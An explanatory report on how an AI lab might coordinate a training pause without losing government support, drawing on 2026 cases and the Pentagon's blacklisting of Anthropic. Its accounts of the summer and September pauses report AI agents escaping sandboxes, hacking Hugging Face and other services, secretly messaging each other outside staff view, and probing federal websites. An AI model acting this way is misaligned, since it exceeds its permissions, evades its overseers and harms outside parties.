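# How an AI lab might frame and coordinate a pause so that officials do not turn to its rivals

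## What could officials do to a lab that pauses?

An AI pause is a company's decision to temporarily stop training or developing its most capable AI models, usually because it doubts that it can control them or prevent their misuse. AI companies, commonly called labs, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They compete to build frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. This competition also matters to governments. US officials treat leadership in AI as part of the country's rivalry with China, and the armed forces use the labs' models.

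A lab that pauses therefore takes a political risk as well as a commercial one. Officials who think the pause weakens the country may withdraw their support from the lab or transfer it to a competitor, a reaction called competitiveness backlash here. They would do this through steering, which is the use of contracts, permits, access or public backing to favor one company over another.

### Four kinds of slowdown

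News reports use "pause" for several different decisions, and officials have more reason to object to some of them than to others.

- A pause, or halt, stops the training or development of a lab's most capable models for a time. OpenAI did this in late September 2026 after its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
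- A training delay postpones the start of one training run while other research goes on. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model (the first stage of training) from November 2026 to January, according to the announcement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.
- A release hold keeps a finished model from the public, or limits it to selected users. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of a company statement quoted by Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.
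- Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Real cases mix these. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, for its latest deployment models. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI titled its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. TIME's headline was *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), and a Turkish newspaper's was *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.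 By the definitions above, this was a pause with a carve-out, an activity that a pause expressly allows to continue.

What officials lose depends on the kind of pause. If the lab only holds back a release, the new model exists and the lab can still give a government customer access to it. A training delay sets officials back some weeks. Switching suppliers starts to look sensible only in a long pause, when officials are left with an aging model while a competitor's improves.

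### The replaceability argument

According to the replaceability argument, a responsible lab's pause achieves little because less careful rivals take its place. Anthropic itself makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it makes some commitments depend on confidence that competitors are doing the same.

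More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and they acknowledged that competition prevents any one lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues that states face the same problem, since each has a strong incentive to defect from a moratorium and nobody could enforce one against a large country.

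In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on the argument. If things have about an 80 percent chance of going right when a careful lab moves quickly, and 60 percent when anyone else does, then the careful lab lowers those odds by stopping alone. This assumes that someone else will certainly take its place. If a pause that no rival exploits would raise the chance to 90 percent, because safety work catches up, then pausing improves the odds as long as the probability of replacement is below one third, since 60 × ⅓ + 90 × ⅔ = 80. The inputs are made up, and changing any of them moves the threshold.

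Still, the calculation shows how government can affect whether a pause is worthwhile. A federal contract gives a rival revenue and experience with demanding users, and help with power and land gives it computing capacity sooner. Both make the rival more likely to replace the paused lab, and enough support could make a worthwhile pause harmful by the lab's own reckoning. A lab that expects officials to support its rival this much may never pause.

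The argument that a pause would hand the lead to more reckless rivals is weaker than its popularity suggests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", yet grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a leader that stops also removes some of what speeds up its rivals. Those rivals are not all reckless either. OpenAI, an obvious replacement for Anthropic, has halted its own training more than once. Who leads also doesn't determine whether anyone has enough time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that safety progress takes time at each stage of development, even if AI systems do most of the alignment work (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Every lab can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

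### Who holds which lever

The US Defense Department (the Pentagon) buys AI for the military and can exclude suppliers from its work. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's classified networks. The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI, in the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models for the US government, and UK AISI does similar testing for the British government. Their influence comes from the evidence they produce, and neither can take a contract away from an American lab.

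The simplest thing officials could do is stop buying from the lab. Each agency chooses what it buys, and standard federal terms let the government end a contract for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. An agency can also act more quietly by letting an agreement run out and giving the next one to a competitor.

Barring a supplier goes further, because it can also affect what other contractors use in their government work. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defense officials can exclude a source over "supply chain risk", defined as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system (quoted in *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*). An American company that merely stops training fits that definition poorly, but the courts may not protect it much. A California federal judge found that the Pentagon had designated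 Anthropic as such a risk in retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. An appeals court in Washington then upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one, and the majority took seriously the risk of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, Law360 reports. A paused lab would have a good reply to the majority's worry, because a pause in training doesn't switch off anything soldiers already use. But judges who defer to the Pentagon on one safety measure might also defer on another.

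Officials could try to compel a lab through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law whose powers belong to the president, who delegates them to cabinet departments. Its main provision lets the government require a company to fill defense orders ahead of all others, and lets it allocate materials, services and facilities. For an AI lab, Lawfare explains, a priority order would put the government first in the queue for the same product that everyone else gets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. It is unclear how far the act could be used against a pause. A priority order suits a model that already exists, but an order to train a new one against the developer's safety judgment is a much larger demand, and Lawfare stresses that the legal analysis differs with each demand.

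The Defense Production Act can also be used to reward companies, not only to compel them. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, writes that administrations of both parties use it to "subsidize favored industries". Analysts once thought the act was unlikely to be used for AI. GovAI's *AI Policy Levers*, an older survey, ranks ten government tools from most to least likely to be used for national security, with federal research spending first, export controls third and the act eighth.

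The Commerce Department can use export controls to require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. A license requirement for a model could cut a lab off from foreign customers while officials consider its application, and because officials have discretion over licenses, they could treat two companies differently. Even the threat of export controls puts pressure on labs. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers give the government confidential access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the arrangement "not-so 'voluntary'" because developers face the prospect of immediate export controls.

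Officials can also influence a lab's access to power and data centers, though the effects take longer to appear. The Energy and Interior departments control federal sites, land and permits, and federal regulators oversee interstate transmission, but states and local utilities decide much of the rest. Data centers take years to build, so losing a site or being moved back in the queue for a grid connection would still affect a lab after its pause ended, even if it needed less electricity during the pause.

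Any senior official, especially the president, can publicly endorse a rival lab. In January 2025, for example, Donald Trump announced Stargate, a privately financed data-center venture involving OpenAI, at the White House. Such an endorsement needs no statute and is almost impossible to challenge in court, and investors and corporate customers notice it.

Lawmakers wrote few of these powers with AI labs in mind, and officials could use any of them either to restrain a lab or to push it to keep going. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act and the export rules among the most promising existing tools for overseeing frontier developers, but an administration that preferred speed to caution would have the same tools.

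### Four conditions for steering

Officials may have the legal power to move support away from a paused lab and still not use it. They generally also need a motive and an adequate substitute, and switching must not be too expensive or disruptive.

Officials' motive for acting against a lab that pauses would be a belief that the pause harms the country or their own plans. That belief was easy to find in 2026. Condon reports that in the week of OpenAI's September halt, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China. The legal justification officials need depends on the action they take. An agency needs hardly any to decline to renew a contract, but if it bars a supplier, it has to defend its findings before a judge.

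Whether officials can find an adequate substitute depends largely on how long the pause lasts. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, a leading lab that stops for six weeks may still have the best model when it resumes, whereas after a six-month halt officials could probably buy a better one elsewhere. The rival must also accept the government's terms and be able to run its model on the government's secure systems. Switching then requires rebuilding software around the new model, retraining staff and obtaining new security approvals. These obstacles protect the paused lab's contracts far better than they protect anything else, since officials can publicly praise a competitor without doing any of that work.

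A lab can try to remove any of the conditions before it pauses. Three measures are meant to reduce officials' motive. The lab can brief security agencies before the halt, so that officials hear its reasons before they form their own view. It can let government testers present the evidence, so that officials don't have to trust a company's account of its own product. It can also explain the halt as protection against adversaries, for instance as time to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and so present it as a contribution to the contest with China. Continuing to serve defense customers with existing models makes switching harder, because the military would have to replace a working system. A joint pause by the main American labs removes the substitute, because officials would have no better domestic supplier to turn to.

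Three of these five measures assume that officials object to the pause because of national security concerns that facts can answer. If their real objection is to a company's politics, all three will probably fail. They can also backfire. The Internet Governance Project argues that Anthropic's own account of AI risk reinforces Washington's tendency to see AI as a weapon in its competition with China, and an official who learns how dangerous a model is may decide that the country needs it sooner. A joint pause leaves officials without an American substitute by slowing every American lab, but this also increases the fear of China that motivated them in the first place. None of the five measures reduces officials' legal powers, which only Congress, the courts or the terms of a lab's own contracts can narrow.

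## How did US officials respond to the slowdowns of 2026?

US officials mostly did not interfere with the slowdowns. OpenAI halted training in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic announced a training delay on November 30. Donald Trump and David Sacks, his former AI czar, dismissed the industry's calls for a general slowdown, but the news reports on the three slowdowns describe no contract, permit or endorsement moving to a rival. This is weak evidence that none did, because many of the reports came out within a day or so of an announcement, and the November delay was only five days old by December 5.

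### The summer pause

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their sandbox, a test environment that normally has no internet access. Hundreds of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut the agents down. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents hacked four other services and had been leaving each other notes for months beforehand on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

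OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. One of these, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), two models were involved, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

Within weeks OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework is an internal policy on what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical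 systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI slowed down in stages. OpenAI says it stopped running frontier models on its research computers immediately after the attack, wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning began in late July, and from August 7 OpenAI also halted any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first.

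OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably taken between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing, Forlini reports.

In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" of Astra. This doesn't show that OpenAI told anyone in government about its two-week training pause in late July, which the company described publicly on August 18, after the pause had ended.

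OpenAI publicly played down the link with the attack. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. It preferred to call the pause pacing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, talked about building tools to coordinate it "across labs and across countries". This made the pause sound like a policy that OpenAI would follow again and that others could adopt.

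The White House official's comment is the closest thing to an administration response to the summer pause, and it contains no complaint. OpenAI's timing helped, because the administration was working out its own process for evaluating models before release and had briefed selected companies on it that same week. A lab that held back a dangerous model and reported doing so was doing roughly what the government wanted.

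Some members of Congress wanted tighter control over AI. They were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an August 10 article posted on the California Democrat's website.

### Anthropic's unannounced pause

Anthropic also paused some training that summer but told the public only afterwards. In mid-August the company was still arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which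 Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by UK AISI.

Nolan quotes no official on the subject, as one would expect, because officials can't interrupt a pause that a lab discloses only after it has resumed training. Protecting a pause this way takes little effort, but it only works for short pauses, since a government customer would notice if new models stopped arriving. It also does nothing to get other labs to slow down, and outsiders can't predict or verify a secret pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the summer pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

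### What Trump and Sacks said in September

By September, Amodei had published his first essay on pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary.

US officials mostly declined to regulate AI. Trump remained opposed to regulation and Congress was far from agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published on September 15. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described warnings about AI as "slamming into political intransigence". But some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

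David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down they should simply do it, without seeking favors in exchange (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, should discipline AI developers, and that the government shouldn't set up an approval system. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), a piece for the conservative site Townhall, presented his reply as a challenge to an industry that acted as if it needed Washington's permission.

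Sacks's position is fairly good news for a lab that wants to pause alone. He had left his post and couldn't award or cancel a contract, but he had been the administration's leading voice on AI, and he treated a voluntary slowdown as a company's own business. A lab could quote him to any official who complained. He also had a point about credibility, since it's hard to believe a company that calls the danger urgent but waits for a law before acting.

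Going by Sacks's reply, labs that want to pause together should not expect an antitrust waiver, meaning some official assurance that the government won't prosecute them. They would want one because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

Trump's refusal to make every lab slow down doesn't mean he objects to one lab doing so. He may not care, or he may assume that the other labs will make up the difference. A pausing lab would face the competitiveness backlash it fears only if officials also decided that this particular company was letting the country down.

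### The September halt

OpenAI stopped training again on September 25. According to Kahn, OpenAI's technical report attributed the stop to an incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical ones computers use. The agent sent questions through it to a public chatbot. Hours before announcing the stop, OpenAI had also disclosed that it was reviewing incidents on federal websites. The headline on Condon's article connected the two, but the website incidents dated from the summer.

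This escape was minor compared with July's, but OpenAI had spent the summer improving its sandboxes to prevent escapes. Kahn notes that it was the first the company had reported since announcing those improvements on August 18.

The September halt went further than the summer one. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (inference means running a model after training). The halt did not cover less capable models. OpenAI set no end date, but said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing further red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for weaknesses). It is unclear when training restarted.

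OpenAI also warned the affected federal agencies about the website incidents, though Condon doesn't report that it told them about the halt in advance. At the Department of Education, agents had found developer keys for accessing government data. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they had taken freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

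OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. If officials hear in advance that pauses will recur, they may see the next one as routine, but they may also see OpenAI as a supplier that could stop developing at any time.

An SEC spokesperson said that "no nonpublic information was accessed", and the Education Department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. In Condon's account, neither agency commented on whether OpenAI should have stopped training.

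Trump made his remark about "putting on brakes" after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreeing to share information on the dangers of AI. He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Condon reads this as a sign that Trump planned no crackdown of his own, which makes it a statement about government policy. Trump doesn't mention OpenAI's halt in the remark, and nothing in Condon's article indicates that a reporter had asked him about it.

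Still, Trump's remark is the most worrying thing any official said about the slowdowns. He said that people who want slower AI development want to stop America's progress, and he tied this to China. An official who took that view of a particular lab would have a motive to turn to its rivals. However, the White House was not consistently hostile. According to Amodei, it backed steps toward placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, in an accord on superintelligence.

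### The November delay

Anthropic's announcement on November 30 is the clearest of the three cases because, according to Amodei, no security incident or specific concern lay behind the decision. He said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

The announcement combined several measures. The main one was the training delay, which will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the others:

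- A release hold. Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. This has already pushed back some launches.
- A waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow.
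- A transfer of staff. More than 100 technical employees are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, among them several of the most senior people in capabilities research. Dozens had moved in the preceding months.

The waiting period matters more than its length suggests because a lab that keeps its newest model out of its research gives up some of the speed AI adds, which Anthropic had called dramatic a few weeks earlier. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further.

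Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay affects a generation of models that doesn't exist yet, and that the current models remain available to existing customers.

Amodei justified the delay as a way to secure the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and as a first step toward rules that he wants Congress to impose on everyone. To explain why Anthropic wasn't stopping altogether, he wrote, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." An official worried about China would largely agree. Johnson reads the essay as saying that Anthropic won't stand by while competitors overtake it and hopes to nudge them into supporting a larger halt.

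The news reports mention no briefing of officials before the announcement. Anthropic may have briefed them privately, but if so, it got no visible credit. In August, by contrast, a White House official confirmed to reporters that OpenAI had been in touch.

Neither Johnson nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes anyone in the White House, Congress or the Pentagon responding to the delay. The public response Lotz reports came from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. So Anthropic's closest rival didn't use the delay to present itself as the more dependable supplier, at least in public.

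Much of the discussion of AI in Congress at the time favored restraint. Johnson describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the midterm elections, and recalls that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority for a new Democratic majority. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than Anthropic and called for a pause on advanced AI. None of this was a response to the delay itself.

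### Did any business move to a rival?

If officials had steered support to a rival lab, that would have left traces such as a contract award, a lapsed agreement, a permit granted to one company before another, or a senior official's praise for a named lab. The reports on the summer pause, the September halt and the November delay mention none of these.

That doesn't settle the matter, because these stories covered the announcements, not government purchasing in the months afterwards. If a program manager at some agency decided in October to buy from Google next year, reporters might not hear of it, and the manager would have no reason to cite OpenAI's halt as the cause. Government contracts also run for months or years, so a decision made in September might not show until well into 2027. Officials have had almost no time to respond to the November delay.

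Even if an agency switched labs publicly, its reason would be hard to identify. If the Education Department had dropped OpenAI in October, it might have done so because OpenAI had stopped training its best models, or equally because OpenAI's agents had picked up developer keys on the department's own systems. Separating the two explanations would require comparing OpenAI's government business with that of labs that had similar incidents and kept training. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

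The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk months before the November delay, in a dispute unrelated to pausing. Defense officials therefore had much less business left to take away from it, so their silence is weak evidence of how they would treat a lab they still relied on.

In 2026, US officials expressed hostility toward slowing down in general, but no one has shown that they acted on that hostility against a lab that slowed down. This offers some reassurance to a lab planning a pause of a few weeks.

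### Why the response may have been mild

The slowdowns were short, or at least officials could expect them to be. Two weeks of missed reinforcement learning is too little for a government customer to notice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but that is probably still too short to make an agency change suppliers. The September halt fits this explanation less well because OpenAI gave no end date, though officials may have guessed from what happened in the summer that it wouldn't take long.

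The incidents themselves better explain why officials tolerated the September halt. Any official who objected would have had to argue that OpenAI should keep running its most capable agents on the day it disclosed what other agents had done on federal websites. The same goes for the summer pause, which followed an attack on another company. People expect a responsible firm to stop after a visible failure, so the pause needs little further defense. Anthropic had no such failure to point to in November. If officials tolerate pauses because of incidents, the November delay should in time attract more criticism than the September halt did.

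For much of the year, an agency annoyed with one lab also couldn't easily have found another with a cleaner record. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over the summer, and Johnson notes that models from Google and Meta had escaped their test environments too. By the end of November, an alternative had begun to emerge, at least on speed. A day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

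Public opinion probably also played a part. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. Given those views, punishing a company for being too careful would have made little political sense in an election year. But the same distrust could work against a lab if officials persuaded voters that it was pausing for its own advantage, for instance to win favorable regulation.

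It's impossible to say which of these reasons mattered most, since they overlap in nearly every case, but they lead to different predictions about what comes next. In January Anthropic will decide whether to begin training its next model or extend the delay. If it extends the delay while OpenAI and Google carry on, officials will face a situation that no lab put them in during 2026: a pause that no incident prompted, that has lasted long enough to harm them in some way, and that leaves them with working American substitutes.

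## When have officials moved work from one AI company to its rivals?

In 2026 the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models and moved the work to OpenAI and other competitors. The nearest precedent was in 2018, when Google decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, and other companies took over its part. Both Google and Anthropic had refused to let the military use their technology for certain purposes, but neither had slowed its research. Officials may treat a supplier that pauses differently from one that defies them.

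### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

The most detailed account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. Most of the facts in it are undisputed. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By March 2026 Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

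Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see what the military typed into Claude or block requests. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and had given Anthropic a top secret clearance during that time.

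In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left little room for compromise.

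Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The Pentagon held that the military decides, within the law, how to use what it buys. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, later wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He based this on a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the limits themselves. But the worry behind Michael's complaint is reasonable, and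 Thayer (2026) puts it more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that the military faces "operational uncertainty" if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. As Lin pointed out, these threats contradict each other, because Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other.

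Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defense.

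Both men announced these decisions on social media, before the Pentagon had made the findings that the law requires. Agencies complied anyway. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Claude the same day, and the personnel office blocked it. The Treasury, the health department and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. Some civilian business went to a rival when one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve a Food and Drug Administration contract.

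OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The deal in effect replaced Claude with ChatGPT on classified systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It then had to amend the agreement, and Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". If OpenAI shared Anthropic's two concerns, those concerns alone don't explain why the Pentagon welcomed one company and expelled the other. Officials may have cared about who would decide disputed uses. They may also have wanted to punish Anthropic for arguing in public.

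Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received it, Michael messaged Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

The lost contract was the smaller part of the damage. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the $200 million ceiling on its agreement, because companies that sell to the military would have to drop Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic made the revenue estimate while trying to win a lawsuit, however, and investors were evidently not put off. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic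 Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin suspended these measures in March and ruled against them in August. Timing was important to her finding of retaliation, because nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

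Lin's ruling gives a lab limited protection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Lin's earlier injunction had expressly allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers. If the Pentagon had stopped buying Claude in February and said nothing, Anthropic would have had very little to sue over.

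The second designation rests on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, according to the opening of the April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under that law. It refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

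On September 25 the same court upheld the designation. The majority said the designation was reasonable given Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, Reuters reports. At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had both raised concerns about the model. Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

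On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress itself had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

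As of late November, the full court had not announced a decision. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of military systems under the second law, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, the most dangerous of these measures for a company of Anthropic's size.

### How hard was Claude to replace?

Replacing Anthropic's products was harder for the Pentagon than Hegseth had implied. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. In June it was still testing models from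 OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

By September 10, Michael put the transition at about 90 percent complete. The most important piece, the Maven Smart System, had moved "months ago", he said in an interview quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The military uses this system, run by the data-analysis company Palantir, to sort and analyze intelligence. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google had left.

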